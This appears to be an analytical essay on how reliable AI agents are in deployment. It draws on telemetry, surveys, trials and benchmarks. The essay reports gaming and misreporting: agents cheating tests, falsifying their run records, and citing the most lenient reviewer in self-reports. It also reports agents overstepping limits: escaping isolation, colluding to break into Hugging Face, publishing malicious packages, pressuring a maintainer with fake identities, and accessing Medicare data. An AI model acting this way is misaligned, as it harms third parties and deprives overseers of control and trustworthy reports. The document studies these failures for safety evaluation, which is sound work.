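Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as "fixed prevalence estimates". They recruited respondents through a summit, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study is more useful for explaining why teams limit their agents than for estimating how many teams do.

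### A million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to the company's models. The results therefore do not depend on who answers a survey. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

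Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Where staff could check the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a customer may review the work later, where Claude cannot see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with no real consequences.

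The 0.8% figure depends heavily on whether one counts calls or jobs. Suppose a coding agent makes 196 reversible edits in one job, while the refund agent makes four calls to settle the kettle case. The refund agent's last call e-mails the customer, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action. Only 0.5% of the 200 calls are then irreversible, but one of the two jobs includes an irreversible action. At 1,000 requests a day, the refund agent would send at least 1,000 such e-mails daily. Anthropic acknowledges that counting calls gives extra weight to long jobs, especially in programming.

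Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The reassuring averages are therefore more representative of programming than of customer service or finance.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

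Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary, though it notes that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate doesn't measure how closely users were watching during the other 91% of turns, because a turn without an interruption is recorded the same way whether or not the user was paying attention.

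On the API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical in a long job. But this means human involvement was lowest on the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It attributes about 70% of planning decisions to users and 80% of execution decisions to Claude. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions. So although Claude Code had far more room to act than most agents in the Pan survey, it usually worked in short stretches on goals a person had chosen.

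The agent's success also varied with the user's expertise. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and counted a session as a verified success if firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation, showed that the user had achieved the goal. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28–33%. Many of the other sessions may also have succeeded without leaving such evidence. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways. If expertise causes part of the gap, success rates from early, skilled users will overstate what a wider public can expect.

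The sample excludes sessions in which the agent works without a user present. These sessions make up a substantial share of activity and most closely resemble wide deployment with high autonomy.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar claims. These companies would earn more if customers believed them, so the evidence deserves a close look.

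Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew smoothly over about three months. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. One argument is that this smooth growth suggests something besides the model's ability was holding the agent back. But the growth could also come from improvements to the product or a change in its users, and it doesn't show that agents would do well if everybody gave them more freedom.

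Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users gave the agent more freedom and got better results. However, the same pattern would appear if the agent had improved and users had always trusted it as much as its abilities warranted, in which case there would be no overhang.

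The third argument uses an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's number is the time a human would need, and a model may finish the same task much faster. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most shops to let an agent handle refunds.

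A rival explanation is that autonomy grows where people can check the results. Anthropic raises this possibility, noting that anyone can run a program to see if it works, whereas checking legal, medical or financial work may require as much expertise as doing it. In that case, users leave capacity unused because they can't yet tell good work from bad. The later data fit this explanation, since each instruction from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. But experts may also just write clearer instructions.

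Another explanation for the ten-step limits in the Pan survey is that the agents aren't good enough yet, as Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They gave models 150 tasks as customer-support agents in a simulated online shop for computer parts. Even with unlimited tool calls, GPT-5.2, the best model available in December 2025, failed about 40% of the tasks.

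Some of the failures would matter to the refund shop. Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which was spelled as one word in the database, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't sell the cards. When a parent asked for a refund on a package that had arrived after a child ordered it without permission, GPT-5 didn't recognise the request as a return.

Experts wrote the tasks to be challenging, and newer models have since appeared, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in real customer service. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the simulated shop, so they have their own commercial interest in finding gaps that training could close. Still, their results show that in late 2025 a shop had good reason to limit its agents even if it could easily check their work.

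Finally, the delay may be institutional. A company may have a capable agent and a way to check its work, but no manager with the authority to change how the work is done. All three explanations can be true, and their relative importance can vary by task. The usage data doesn't show how much each contributes, because it records how much autonomy people gave agents, not what would have happened if they had given more.

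### Adoption and profit

Company surveys show wider use but few signs of a matching rise in profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of the respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

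Programming is less dominant in this survey than in Anthropic's data. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents worked at companies scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Anthropic's data counts tool calls, but in the survey a company with a modest document-search agent counts as much as one whose coding agents make millions of calls. Agents have therefore spread across more kinds of work than the tool calls suggest, though probably with less activity in each.

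Thirty-seven percent of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. This figure covers all uses of AI, including chatbots, so it can't show whether agents are profitable. It also wouldn't reflect higher profits from AI at companies that already had some. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, however, because the share reporting both significant value and at least 5% of operating profit from AI stayed at about 6%.

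That small group was more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents in most business functions. It was also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output and redesigned its workflows around AI. In a commentary included by Tinkoff and colleagues, their colleague Tara Balakrishnan concludes that the main limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. This supports the institutional explanation, but McKinsey sells advice on organisational change, and the survey relies on what respondents say about their own companies. Companies may also profit more and adopt agents sooner because they are well run, not because one causes the other.

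### Trials with looser limits

In a few trials, researchers have given agents much more freedom and published the failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and was supposed to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for calls to its model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the results.

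The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft.

But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned sensible initial hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

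The agents also had trouble using criticism. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised but listed them among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In their final reports, both agents cited the most lenient outside AI reviewer, although the other reviews were far less favourable. They did not hide or misrepresent any experiments, but someone who relied on those reports would have thought the papers were better than they were.

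Both papers also failed a conduct check by exceeding the conference's nine-page limit despite explicit instructions. A few lines of code could have enforced the limit.

The sample is tiny, and the graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or harness probably doesn't explain the result. The trial suggests that an agent may be able to carry out every step without being able to judge whether the whole is any good. It also supports the view that ease of checking matters, because a badly chosen experiment doesn't give the immediate signal that a crashed program does.

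Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in a blog post also titled *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system. It lost money. Anthropic later recounted that employees talked the agent into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

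For a second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to a newer model and added a second agent as chief executive to set goals and approve strategy. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable, though serious weaknesses remained. Because the organisers changed several things at once, the improvement cannot be credited to the new model or the chief executive agent alone.

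In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna decides what to sell and at what price. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one of the early problems. Fortune (2026) describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". In one café the agent posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and Andon Labs has built in protections for them. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the company presents the shop as a controlled experiment.

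Early revenue was only about $2,000, according to a summary of press reports by the Retail Owners Institute. The summary quotes Backlund, one of the founders, as saying that Luna can buy stock, set prices and find staff, but that turning a profit may need something more strategic. This resembles the research trial, where the agents also handled individual tasks better than the business as a whole. But a new shop with a human owner might also have sold little in its first weeks, and nobody ran one for comparison.

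### What selection allows one to infer

Most of this evidence comes from agents that people decided to keep, working within limits that people chose. A limit can therefore be common among these agents without having helped them survive. Suppose companies start 100 agent projects, 68 with short runs and 32 with long ones, and half of each group fail. Of the 50 that survive, 34, or 68%, have short runs. This matches the share that Pan and colleagues found, even though short runs made no difference to survival in this example.

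The interviews give better reason to think the limits help, because the teams said they deliberately restrict autonomy to keep their agents reliable. In the full survey, research prototypes took more steps than deployed agents, perhaps because teams shorten the runs before release or because prototypes attempt different tasks.

Limits on an agent also hide its errors. Suppose the refund agent makes 30 wrong decisions in 1,000, and an employee who approves each payment catches 25 of them. Five reach customers, so the shop sees an error rate of 0.5%. Without the employee, the rate would be 3%. The shop could measure that higher rate by also recording every proposal the employee rejects. Anthropic's telemetry comes closest to such a record. In it, 32% of interruptions in Claude Code supplied missing technical context or corrections, but this figure combines the user's omissions with the agent's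 mistakes.

The deployments therefore suggest that agents worked well enough with their limits for many organisations to keep using them this way. They don't show that the agents would have failed with fewer limits, since most of the organisations never tried that. To find out how much the employee's approval contributes, the refund shop could let the agent pay a random tenth of small refunds without it, and later compare those payments with the order records and identity logs.

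## Do results from controlled settings carry over?

Suppose the shop's staff trial ends with an error rate of about 1%, and the owner expects the same rate once any customer can write to the agent. That expectation is reasonable only if:

- the agent meets a similar mix of tasks;
- its permissions give it no more reach than before;
- nobody new is trying to mislead it;
- it behaves the same way when it has no reason to suspect a test;
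- the limits on it actually hold.

The shop ran its trial under one set of conditions, so the trial can't show what happens when one of them changes. In 2026, much of the evidence about changed conditions came from tests that went wrong.

### Tasks, permissions and company

The easiest change to allow for is a different mix of tasks. If p_k is the share of cases of kind k, and e_k is the agent's error rate on them, the overall error rate is the sum of p_k × e_k over all kinds. Suppose the refund agent errs on 0.5% of simple claims and 10% of disputed ones. If 5% of claims in the staff trial are disputed, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. If 20% of the public's claims are disputed and the error rate on each kind stays the same, the overall rate is 2.4%.

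A shop that kept separate error rates for each kind of claim could work this out in advance, except for claims from thieves, because the staff trial included none.

The same permission can affect more people after deployment than it did in a trial. In the staff trial the e-mail tool reaches 20 colleagues, but in public use it reaches strangers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access in July 2026 so that they could download the tools they needed for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent used that access to try to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit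 that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A permission that did no harm in a trial may therefore do harm when a newer model has it.

As an agent gains users, it also meets new adversaries, some of whom will try prompt injection. Wide deployment also brings agents into contact with each other, and a trial of a single agent cannot show how they will interact. Mitchell and colleagues describe a mundane failure in which agents working on a shared task don't pass on or ask for information that one of them needs.

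A more serious form occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", while others refused and left.

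Only a minority of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began did. An average failure rate doesn't show this kind of dependence. Suppose 1,000 agents each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical round, but if they follow one another, most rounds may have no failures and a bad one may have hundreds.

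### When the score depends on the marking

Even a test's own result can be unclear. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR got three answers:

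| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

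How testers score cheating matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Out of ten long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the four attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the same ten attempts could put the horizon below, above or exactly at the length of these tasks.

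Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

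A shop needs to know how much of the work an agent does as asked, and counting cheating as failure comes closest to measuring that. For example, an agent that marks a refund case as closed without paying the customer hasn't done the work. But this method can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the harness's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in a workplace could be higher or lower than in the test.

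OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Behaviour under test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models were less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being tested. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

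Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of test cases as tests. It skips the identity check in 0.1% of those cases, but in 2% of the cases it takes to be real. The measured violation rate is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. In live use, where the agent takes every case to be real, the rate is 2%. At 1,000 requests a day, the shop would expect about five violations and get 20. Running more test cases wouldn't close this gap, because it would only make the 0.48% estimate more precise.

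Agents can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such case on the test machines with the unsuspected internet connection. Early in the run, the model Mythos 5 correctly wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be an attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and published the package. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

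Suspecting a test can make an agent more careful or less careful, probably depending on what the test seems to reward. For example, the suspicion gives an agent a reason to behave well in a test of honesty, but removes a reason to hold back in a hacking exercise. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the effect simply by assuming that agents behave worse in deployment than in tests.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack went further and tried to influence how they were scored. OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was cheating by looking up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained the correct answer illegitimately and believed that the scorer would read the record of their run and disqualify them, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. At least 20% of the agents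 whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. All the falsifications found were small trials, but the researchers cannot rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. Because there were over a thousand very long records, they also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

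This is a problem for conduct checks, which depend on records. If the refund agent could edit the log of identity checks, the log would be least reliable when the shop most needed it.

It also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because a developer that catches cheating would probably also catch something worse. But METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally have before a release. This barrier is partly institutional, because developers could grant that access, and partly technical, because a tester with full access would still need a way to distinguish a model that behaves well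 from one that does so only when it suspects a test.

### Limits that failed

OpenAI had cut the agents in its test off from the internet and from each other, but it let them install software through an internal service. The agents exploited vulnerabilities in that service to get around both restrictions. The first known message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much agents were communicating. They blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

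The repair closed one route, but agents with impossible tasks still had a reason to look for another. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

In Anthropic's tests, the connection was already open, so the agents did not have to escape. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to break into the systems of three organisations. In four runs, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but continued. A newer internal model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

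In the fourth case, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learnt of this in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it e-mailed a publicly available address. The company maintains that the model reached no personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October and said it would have been better to inform the government even with partial information. Medicare's website was one of several Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents had breached. The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*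 (2026).

The four operators took very different amounts of time to recognise what had happened:

| Incident | Activity began | Operator recognised it | What led to the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April | 24 July | A review of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
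| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring |
| Medicare access | 18 June | August | A review of old incidents after the Hugging Face attack |

Two of the four incidents were found only because an earlier incident had prompted a search. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. A company that reports no incidents may therefore have had none or may not have looked for them. The same is true of a business deployment with a clean record, unless someone has searched the logs.

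The failures call for different remedies. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped reveal the open connection, so that barrier was institutional. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about, which is closer to a technical barrier. Better methods would not have shortened the delay in telling Australia, because OpenAI already knew about the access.

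### The case that real use is safer

Someone who runs a refund agent could fairly object that these incidents have little to do with refunds. In at least three of the four, the agents' task was to break into something. The operators had also removed protections that customers normally get, to measure the models' full capabilities. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents could not hand them to a person, as the refund agent can with a difficult case.

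OpenAI has some evidence for this view. After the attack it measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. Anthropic likewise states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and the configurations it tested are not on sale. Ordinary defences helped too, since a human maintainer rejected the malicious code. (AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.)

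This is a good reason not to apply the failure rates from these tests to ordinary businesses, but a weaker reason to think that those businesses are safe.

The hundredfold reduction is OpenAI's figure, and it depends on ChatGPT's harness and instructions. A shop that uses the same model with its own harness and instructions can't assume the same benefit. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors used in its investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate may be too optimistic for new kinds of failure.

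Testers built these tests to measure hacking ability and did not expect the agents to deceive strangers or attack other companies, so it is only partly true that they designed the tests to provoke failure. AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. A test that is harsh in one respect can still miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, because some of AISI's agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

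The Medicare case may be harder to dismiss. According to OpenAI, the model reached the statistics while searching for answers, and Kwon described the Australian breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". Agents at work also search for answers, so they could overstep in a similar way. But the model was unreleased and under evaluation, and one case cannot show how often such a task goes wrong.

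Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when agents are widely deployed. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of demanding tests but only 0.01% of live cases. A shop that handles 1,000 requests a day would still have about one such case every ten days, and a thousand shops of that size would have about 100 a day in total.

Nobody knows whether 0.01% is close to the true rate. Published rates differ enormously, even among cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that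 a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day.

The gap between one in 23,500 and one in 12 is probably due more to differences between the tests than to differences between the models. AISI opened the internet connection on purpose and counted any action outside the scope of the exercise, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total covers every run in which the model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

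No comparable figure exists for ordinary business use. Calculating one would require a count of live runs, an agreed definition of an unsanctioned action, and a search for such actions in a random sample of the runs. In their voluntary practices of October 2026, US agencies invite developers to report incidents and near-misses, according to National Law Review. These reports would add to the number of known failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs without failures.

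## Reliability and how much testing can establish

If a refund agent settles 90% of requests correctly, the shop still doesn't know whether it always fails on the same kind of case, whether a customer could change its decision by rewording the request, or whether a typical failure is a late e-mail or an emptied account. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control handle such questions, and found four recurring properties. A reliable system gives the same result when repeated (consistency), keeps working when conditions change a little (robustness), gives warning when it is likely to fail (predictability) and does limited harm when it fails (safety).

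### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent gets the same result each time by running every task several times and recording the share of runs that succeed, p. The variance of the results, p(1 − p), is highest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Their measure of outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

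Two agents can both succeed in 90% of runs but differ in consistency. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the steady agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the other. If consistency is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the chance of success on a task, the erratic agent scores 0.64 and the steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent gets through five runs of a task without a failure only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A shop can find out which requests the steady agent fails and send those to an employee, but with the erratic agent, no group of requests is safe to leave unchecked.

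With five runs per task, the erratic agent will often succeed on all five by luck, so its measured score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Other researchers report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts, or pass@k, the chance that it succeeds at least once. For the steady agent, both are 90% at k = 5. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is over 99.99% and pass^5 is 59%, so reporting only pass@5 makes the worse agent look better.

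Estimating pass^k takes many more than k runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, and estimates its chance of satisfying eight users in a row at 2.2%. That is the number of ways to pick eight successful trials (1) divided by the number of ways to pick any eight (45). But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all of eight independent attempts about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The estimate is right on average over many sets of ten trials, but a single set can only give 0%, 2%, 20% or 100%.

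### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues change the conditions by making tools fail, altering the format of data, and rewording the request. A refund agent that isn't robust might read a time-out from the order system as proof that the order doesn't exist.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence in the cases it gets right than in those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every case, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help the shop decide which cases an employee should see. Having the agent escalate cases when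 it is unsure therefore depends on discrimination.

To assess safety, Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the worst breach is in each run. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three properties, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

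### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, changed date formats and field names, and reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was, and they used a language model to search the records for broken rules.

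Over that period, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed on both. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Consistency stayed weak, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some became less accurate when the researchers rephrased the question.

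Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was a poor guide to which cases they got wrong, so an employee who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have missed many errors.

The claim that reliability barely improved depends partly on how one measures it. The accuracy and consistency figures below come from three model pages on the group's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

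| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs of a task both succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 75% |

The last column follows approximately from the two before it. Two runs of a task both succeed with probability p². Since (2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1, the mean of p² is (consistency + 4 × accuracy − 1) / 4.

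Claude 3 Haiku scores almost as high on consistency as GPT-5.5 because it fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate reliability from ability. But the shop wants an agent that succeeds repeatedly, and by that measure GPT-5.5 is a large improvement on these tasks over GPT-5.2, which came out four months earlier. GPT-5.5 is also better at ranking its own answers. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed run, it had higher confidence in the successful one 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for chance.

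GPT-5.5 is less consistent on GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page lists its overall consistency as 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. Its accuracy on GAIA is 62.8%. Overall consistency also measures whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of resources each time. According to the tracker's summary, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

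### Two objections and some limits

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways if that accuracy is less than perfect. Some people object that reliability needs no separate attention, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely claim full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which no model has reached on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

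The reply is sound for a model that is right 80% of the time, but it weakens well before accuracy reaches 100%. At a given average accuracy a, consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% but 0.96 at 99%. An agent that handles 99% of refunds correctly is therefore almost certain to be consistent. The shop then needs to know how often the remaining errors are serious, and 26 tasks are too few to measure this.

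Another objection is that people don't always want reliability in this sense. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight whichever measures conflict with their purpose. Variety is rarely useful in a refund agent, since two customers with the same broken kettle should get the same answer.

The study has several limits. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could give different results. A language model judged the rule violations. The researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum where they could, so agents in normal use may vary more. In earlier versions of the GAIA tests, agents could find the answers in a file they could access or on websites that copy the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked the routes they found.

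The 15 models also do not include the newest generation. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, tests GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It gives an agent credit for a task only if every decision is correct on all three attempts. In one of its three task groups, 11 of 13 agents earned no credit, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, earned credit on 11% of tasks.

This standard is harsh, and it doesn't separate inconsistency from inability. The small model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts on each of 18 tasks of one type, so it was consistent but incapable. On 48 tasks of another type, it was inconsistent, succeeding at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%. On one of these groups, GPT-6 Astra was consistent, solving each task either all three times or not at all. Newer models can therefore still be erratic, though a test of analytical work is weak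 evidence about refunds.

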